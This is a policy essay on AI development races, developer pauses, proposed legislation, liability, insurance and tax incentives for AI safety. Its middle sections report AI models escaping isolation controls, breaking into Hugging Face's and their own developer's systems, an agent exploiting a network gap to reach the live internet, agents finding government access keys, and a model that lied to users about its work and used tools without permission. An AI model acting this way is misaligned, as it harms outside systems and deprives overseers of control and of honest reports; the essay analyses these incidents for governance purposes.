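Askell and colleagues list trust among the conditions that help firms cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, trust doesn't help, because A does better by rushing even if it is certain that B will delay. Suppose instead that rushing alone brings 7 rather than 10, perhaps because customers are wary of an untested model. A should then delay if it thinks the chance that B will delay is above two-thirds, and rush if it is lower. Anything that makes B's promises more believable can therefore change A's decision.

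### What the example leaves out

Real firms face this choice again with every new model. A firm that rushes today gains 2 (10 instead of 8), but if its competitor responds by rushing from then on, the first firm loses 3 in every later round (5 instead of 8). Two firms can therefore keep delaying without any outside penalty, as long as each values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and it fails if a single round might decide the whole race, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

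The table also counts only the firms' own gains, and it assumes that they are better off when both delay. A delay that mainly protects outsiders might leave the firms with 4 each, less than the 5 they get by rushing. They would then have no reason to agree to a delay, even if they trusted each other fully. A penalty for rushing would have to be larger than 6 to make delaying the best choice in every case.

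A developer can have reason to delay on its own when the delay fixes something that would have hurt it. If the repair is worth 3 to a firm, it gets 6 from delaying alone and 5 from rushing, so it will delay even if its competitor doesn't.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it.

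OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

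The Next Web reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, said it did not need to slow down, so in the example's terms OpenAI was delaying alone.

The second pause came after an AI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not access the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

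OpenAI was also investigating agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, and another in which they reposted public Securities and Exchange Commission information elsewhere online. No nonpublic information appears to have leaked.

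Customers would hardly have noticed the problems behind either pause. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running in September, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Those most at risk were outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the government agencies.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its models had broken into its own research systems, among others, and a company can't safely use models it can't contain. It was under pressure from lawmakers, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could have freed some capacity for customers, which would have reduced the cost of the delay, but OpenAI gave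 only safety reasons in its August statement.

The pauses are therefore consistent with the race argument. They show that a developer will delay alone when its own systems and reputation are in danger and the delay is short. The two pauses totaled about 25 days, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models during them. No leading developer has delayed for a year to protect outsiders, which would be a much harder test of its willingness to delay alone.

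Anthropic later slowed some of its work. According to the same Beijing report, Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments three times in more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the setup of some training environments and paused nonessential training.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse in two respects:

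- It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
- It was more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Jain said that development should be safe both inside the company and when a model reaches users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

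Unlike the containment failures, these faults would have mattered to customers. A programmer whose agent falsely reports that it has run the tests may ship broken software. A business whose agent emails a supplier without permission has to deal with the consequences. Outsiders would have benefited from the decision too, since an agent that uses unsafe tools can damage their systems, but OpenAI had a reason to hold the model back even without considering them.

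Even so, releasing the model might not have cost OpenAI money. Customers can't easily tell when an agent is deceiving them, and many might have accepted some dishonesty in return for better work. OpenAI acted on the flattering GPT-4o update only after releasing it, but in September 2026 it acted on its test results before any customer could complain.

Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because it could still sell the previous Astra. Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable anyway. It gave up only the income from one improvement until the next model arrived. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases in general.

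### Promises to pause

Since 2023, many leading developers have published policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. METR, the research group that proposed the idea, counts twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some include a promise to stop, such as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

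In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued, much as in the race argument, that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In the two-firm example, this is a firm refusing to accept 3 while its competitor gets 10. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

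The withdrawal shows that a company's promise guarantees little if the company can rewrite it. Unlike the carmakers' braking pledge, Anthropic's promise also bound only one company. On the other hand, if Anthropic would have abandoned the promise under pressure, keeping it could have misled governments into thinking they didn't need their own rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also argues that competition can make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

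This benefits a developer that competes for scarce researchers. But Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence, and the method should work best for practices that are easy to copy, which a long delay is not. Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that delays long enough to lose its lead will lose some of that influence.

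### Proposals for common rules

A rule that applies to all developers makes delay cheaper for each of them. Suppose two equal competitors each have a new model ready that would bring in $5 million a day from new demand. If only one releases its model, the other also loses $15 million a day to it. Waiting 60 days alone costs a company $20 million a day, or $1.2 billion. If both wait, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses only the $5 million a day, or $300 million.

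In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to his staff about a coordinated voluntary pause. Siddiqui notes that competitors might find it hard to agree on one. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could also break competition law, which is one reason to involve governments.

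The same week, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that the heads of other leading AI companies supported his call for a slowdown. OpenAI has since said that it favours combining joint action by developers with government measures that change their incentives. In another policy statement, it promised to work on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and to seek international rules on when development should slow down or stop.

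Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

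That wait would allow at most about four to six such steps a year, if developers began work on each step only after the previous wait had ended. Suppose a step now takes 120 days. A 60-day wait would stretch it to 180 days and cut the number of steps from three a year to two. If AI did most of the research and a step took only 10 days, the same wait would cut the number from about 36 a year to five. The rule would therefore matter most if progress became very fast, which is the situation Amodei wants it for. Developers could weaken the rule by splitting a large improvement into many small ones, so the law would need a good definition of "much stronger".

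In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Permission to continue would then depend on evidence instead of a fixed number of days. The eventual aim is a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI admits that nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI. Its own case in September rested on a false assumption about internet access, which suggests that outsiders should check the documents.

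### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Rules can protect large companies. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, and one with $500 million pays 10%. Lawmakers could avoid much of this advantage for large companies by exempting smaller developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones.

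The wait itself less clearly favors the leader. If every developer has to wait 75 days at the same level of ability, a company that is 60 days behind stays 60 days behind. Without the rule, the leader could use its stronger model immediately and might pull further ahead. Anthropic has also adopted some of the proposals before any law requires them, including giving evaluators employee-like access. That makes it harder to believe the plan is only meant to burden competitors, though it is little evidence of whether the details are in the public interest.

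*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection from the opposite political direction. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and wants regulation. But Karpf doubts that Amodei should decide how fast the industry goes, because his company, Anthropic, was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection supports having someone else write the rules, but doesn't weaken the case for having them.

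Others doubt that slowing down is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong about that, a 90-day wait would only postpone the danger. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that AI's benefits are too large to forgo, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

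Foreign competition is also the Trump administration's main objection. Condon quotes Trump saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "we're leading China by a lot". In the two-firm example, an American law could impose the penalty of 3 on an American firm but not on a Chinese one. If the Chinese firm rushed, the American firm would get 3 by obeying the law and 2 by breaking it, so it would obey. Without the law, it would get 5 by rushing too.

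How serious this is depends on the size of the lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If American developers are 180 days ahead and Chinese developers never wait, two 90-day delays use up the whole lead. A large lead is therefore a reason to think the United States can accept some delays, but not an unlimited number. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers had too few chips or relied on copying American models.

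Amodei's answer is to keep restricting chip exports while seeking an agreement with China on safety. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed White House plans for a hotline between the two countries to report incidents. A joint delay would be much harder than sharing information, because each government would need a way to check what was happening in the other's data centres. The employees' letter in July asked for research on tools for such checks.

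## Making AI safety pay through liability, insurance and purchasing

Liability and financial incentives leave the choice to developers but change what they gain by choosing safety, whereas a mandatory wait forces every developer to delay. Liability raises s, the share of the harm to outsiders that a firm must pay for. Cheaper insurance, extra sales and tax credits raise b, the firm's gain in savings and sales. American card companies used liability against payment fraud in 2015. This spread the safer technology quickly but had a much weaker effect on fraud.

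### The chip-card liability shift

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copying almost impossible. The chip works only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that can read it. Banks generally paid for fraud in American shops, so a shop that bought a chip terminal was paying to reduce a bank's losses.

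In the United States, Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks drove the switch to chip cards, whereas other countries often relied on government initiatives or mandates. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes the rule that the networks announced in 2011 and 2012. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would pay for counterfeit fraud on a chip card. If both the shop and the bank had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank would still pay. Visa used the line "Why it pays to adopt new technology" in *EMV Liability Shift*, a leaflet for merchants.

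In the rule's first year, shops lost about $9 to fraud per $10,000 of stripe payments without a PIN, and about 2 cents per $10,000 of chip payments. A shop with $1 million a year in card sales would lose about $900 a year with an old terminal and $2 with a new one. If a new terminal cost $600, it would pay for itself in about eight months.

In September 2015, 392,000 merchant locations had working chip terminals. A year later, 36% of storefronts accepted chip cards (Visa, 2016), and by June 2019, 80% did, or 3.7 million locations (Visa, 2019). Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, reports that the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments made by chip rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

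The rule also made many small and medium-sized shops pay for fraud even though they had bought new terminals. Each terminal needed certification before it could process chip payments, and there was a backlog. In July 2016 Visa stopped charging merchants for counterfeit purchases under $25.

### What happened to fraud

Visa reports that counterfeit losses fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at merchants that had upgraded, and by 62% across all merchants. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) gives much less encouraging figures for debit cards. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021 and still 8.0 in 2023. In Australia and France, the rate was about 0.1 basis points in 2021.

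Both sets of figures may be correct, since Visa's include credit cards and stop in 2019. The later rise is probably related to the magnetic stripe, which stayed on the cards. Thieves can copy it with a device hidden in a cash machine or fuel pump, then make a card with a damaged chip so that the shop's terminal reads the stripe instead. The bank generally pays for that kind of fraud, so a shop with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the card.

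A chip doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen card unless the card also requires a PIN, and American cards often don't. Visa's liability shift didn't cover lost and stolen cards. Debit card fraud involving lost and stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021 on the type of network that Visa and Mastercard run.

Some card thieves may have moved online after the liability shift, as they did in other countries, but many had no need to, because fraud in shops was still fairly easy. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online spending was also growing quickly, however, which would raise remote fraud even if no thieves had moved. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) divides remote debit card fraud by remote spending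 and finds that, on the larger networks, the rate rose less in the two years after the shift than in the two years before it.

The liability shift therefore rewarded shops for installing a particular device, and they installed it. A shop that tried to stop counterfeit cards some other way would still have had to pay for any that got through. A rule like this suits a problem with a known remedy. The shift also depended on the card networks, which recorded every payment and could take the money back from the shop's account. Nobody keeps such a record of the harm AI does, so victims usually have to go to court.

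### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of its publication, points out that the directive's introduction treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Several of its provisions could raise s for AI developers:

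- Anyone who suffers harm can claim, including people who never used the product.
- A company can't escape liability to victims through its contract terms, as software companies often try to.
- Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect is likely can have the court presume it, unless the developer proves otherwise.
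- A developer that controls its product after the sale remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, or that it fails to fix with a safety update.

However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A company whose coding agent deletes its database therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither does a person who loses only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose clients bear any losses its AI agent causes.

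A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which might protect it when a model does damage during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, but Hugging Face couldn't have claimed even without this exemption, because the directive compensates people, not companies.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence depends on what the whole field knew, so a developer gains nothing by failing to test its own model. But the industry has slightly less reason to invent better ways of finding hidden faults, since each new method makes the defence harder to use.

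The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens supported this, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

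### Lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five private lawsuits in the same week, and Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and flattery that makes users dependent. Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

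Many of the private cases are about deaths and mental illness. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes an earlier case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Even a company that defeats such allegations has to pay its lawyers and hand over documents.

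The lawsuits give OpenAI a reason to protect its users, especially children, but they may also discourage companies from being open about safety. A company accused of making false claims about safety can respond by making its products safer or by saying less about safety. The states also quote OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, so another developer's lawyers might advise against disclosing a similar accident.

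### Harm that liability can't reach

A person harmed by a chatbot usually has a record of the conversation, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attackers used. If any of five models could have written the malicious code, each has perhaps a 20% chance of being responsible, so the hospital's patients can't show that any particular one probably wrote it. Relaxed standards of proof like the EU's don't help them.

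Victims do better if they can identify several companies that share the blame. Suppose a start-up's agent and the model it runs on are both defective and together cause €9 million of harm. Under the EU directive, courts can hold each company liable for the whole amount. If the start-up has only €1 million, the victims can collect the rest from the model's developer. This gives a rich developer a reason to be careful about which start-ups it supplies.

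Even when victims can trace the harm to one developer, the largest disasters would cost more than any company could pay, however strict the law. The EU directive lets governments set up schemes to compensate the victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. If all developers paid the same amount into such a scheme, careful developers would subsidise careless ones. Basing payments on each developer's safety record would make the scheme work more like insurance.

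### Insurance

Mill insurers made sprinklers a condition of cover, but many of today's insurers are avoiding AI risks instead. Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses haven't checked whether they still have cover. Jergler (2026) described the same trend in August in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Rosanes (2026) says in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims. The title of Lyons (2026), *Arising Out of AI?*, suggests that the new exclusions will cause disputes too, because so much ordinary business now involves AI in some way.

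An exclusion can give a company that can afford its losses more reason to prevent them than it would have if an insurer paid for everything. But the company also loses the inspections and advice that the mill owners received, and if a company can't pay, its victims may get nothing.

Insurers may avoid covering AI partly because many customers may rely on the same model. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, expects about 100 claims a year. If all the customers use one model and the claims come from a fault in it, the insurer might receive no claims for 99 years and 10,000 in the next. Factory fires were much easier to insure because a fire in one mill seldom spread to another town.

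Insurers also have few past losses to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. An insurer needs to know how much a safeguard reduces claims to reward it fairly. Suppose one company in 100 makes a claim each year, and a safeguard cuts that to one in 200. The insurer would need about 4,700 company-years of records with the safeguard, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

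Some insurers offered discounts for antilock brakes before they had this evidence, and early claims data showed no savings. Discounts for ordinary computer security could repeat the mistake. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says standard security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so she has an interest in making this claim.

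Some start-ups combine the safeguard with the insurance. Harbor, a San Francisco company that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and use its own money to cover the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Like the mill mutuals, Harbor would lose money if its safeguards failed, so it would have good reason to make them work. But the $10 million it raised would cover only ten losses of $1 million. Like any liability insurer, it would also have a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties only if its customers were liable for that harm.

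### What large buyers can ask for

A large customer can require safeguards in its contracts even if the law doesn't require them. A bank has good reason to demand that an AI agent never leak its data, but much less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital. Governments are more promising customers because they are supposed to care about harm to the public as well.

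*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for the US government. Developers that led on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance with regulations and access to government data for safety research. Arbel cites a recent confrontation between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. A customer with that much power can also press a developer to relax its safeguards, so the effect on safety depends on what the government wants.

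Whether a federal purchasing requirement protects other customers also depends on how easily a developer can make a special version for the government. Suppose federal contracts bring in $100 million a year in profit, and the required safeguard would cost $60 million to add to all the developer's products. The developer would add it to keep the contracts. But if it could build a separate government model for $20 million, it would do that instead, and everyone else would keep the version without the safeguard.

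App stores, cloud providers and chip makers could in principle set safety conditions for AI developers, who need computing power and a way to reach customers. The card networks and browser makers were in a similar position, but they also wanted to protect their own business or users. A cloud provider that turned away a careless developer would lose a large customer, perhaps to a competitor that set no conditions. It would have more reason to set them if it had to pay for part of any damage the developer caused.

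### Tax credits and prizes

Arbel's charter is part of a wider plan to reward safety instead of punishing the lack of it. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel develop the tax part of the plan. They say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the rewards while the public bears the worst risks. Their proposals include a tax credit for safety research, incentives for customers who buy safe products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

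The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on, and hundreds of new drugs followed. Arbel thinks AI companies could respond similarly. OpenAI once promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by Arbel's account gave it only 1% to 2%.

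Safety research is harder to define than a drug for a rare disease. Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection, but thinks rich companies would be irrational to risk their reputations by diverting modest subsidies to other work. But a company could claim the credit without diverting anything. Training on human feedback makes models both safer and more useful, so the company would do it anyway. With a 20% credit, a company that already spent $500 million on such training would receive $100 million without changing anything. If the credit applied only to increases, the company would have to spend another $100 million to receive $20 million.

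Arbel suggests giving customers a credit of, say, 10% on the price of AI services that pass a safety certification. A certified service could then charge about 11% more than an uncertified one and cost the customer the same. That would just cover the 10% alignment tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive, but not the 43% tax in the earlier example of a model with readable reasoning. Certification could also help customers recognise safe products, unlike Akerlof's buyers, who couldn't tell good products from bad ones. But it would have to include tests for problems such as hidden deception, and Arbel admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet.

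The plan also includes a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public ranking of developers by safety. Arbel writes that prestige "cannot be reliably fabricated", but also says that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so a developer could climb a badly designed ranking just by building a more capable model. As evidence that recognition works, Arbel cites a US workplace safety programme whose members have about half the usual injury rate. Safer workplaces are more likely to join, so the programme may not have caused much of the difference.

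### Could AI have a "Volvo moment"?

Arbel says that American AI "needs its Volvo moment". Volvo gave away its three-point seat belt design and became famous for safety, and Arbel thinks AI companies could also find that safety sells.

Volvo profited from its reputation, but giving away the seat belt design didn't make American drivers want belts, and most wore them only once the law required it. Arbel acknowledges that the belt took decades to become universal, but an AI developer's safeguards might not have that long to spread.

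Volvo's customers were also buying protection for themselves and their families. An AI company could build a similar reputation for agents that don't delete files or lie about their work. The company would find it much harder to charge extra for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist, because the buyer is very unlikely to be the victim. A customer credit could pay for that kind of safety, but the money would come from taxpayers rather than the market.

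### Which of these methods depend on law

Like mandates, liability and tax credits depend on law. They let a developer choose its own methods, but a legislature or court has to decide what the developer pays or receives. Arbel argues that rewards are easier to pass in Washington than mandates because they don't slow American companies down. Congress would still have to fund them, and officials would still have to define a safe AI system, which is also one of the hardest parts of writing a mandate. A 10% credit for certified services would put uncertified competitors at the same price disadvantage as a tax on them would.

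Insurance is private, but a company buys liability cover only because the law might make it pay damages. Even the chip-card rule depended partly on law. American law limits how much cardholders can lose to fraud, so most of the cost stayed with banks and shops, and the card networks had to decide how to divide it. If cardholders had borne the losses, the industry would have had less reason to replace the magnetic stripe.

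Requirements from private customers depend least on law, but they are the least likely to protect people other than the customer. They can still affect the law later, because American courts judge negligence by whether a company took reasonable care. Arbel points out that practices which spread through rewards can become the standard of care. A developer that refused a safeguard most of its competitors had adopted voluntarily might then have to pay for harm the safeguard could have prevented.
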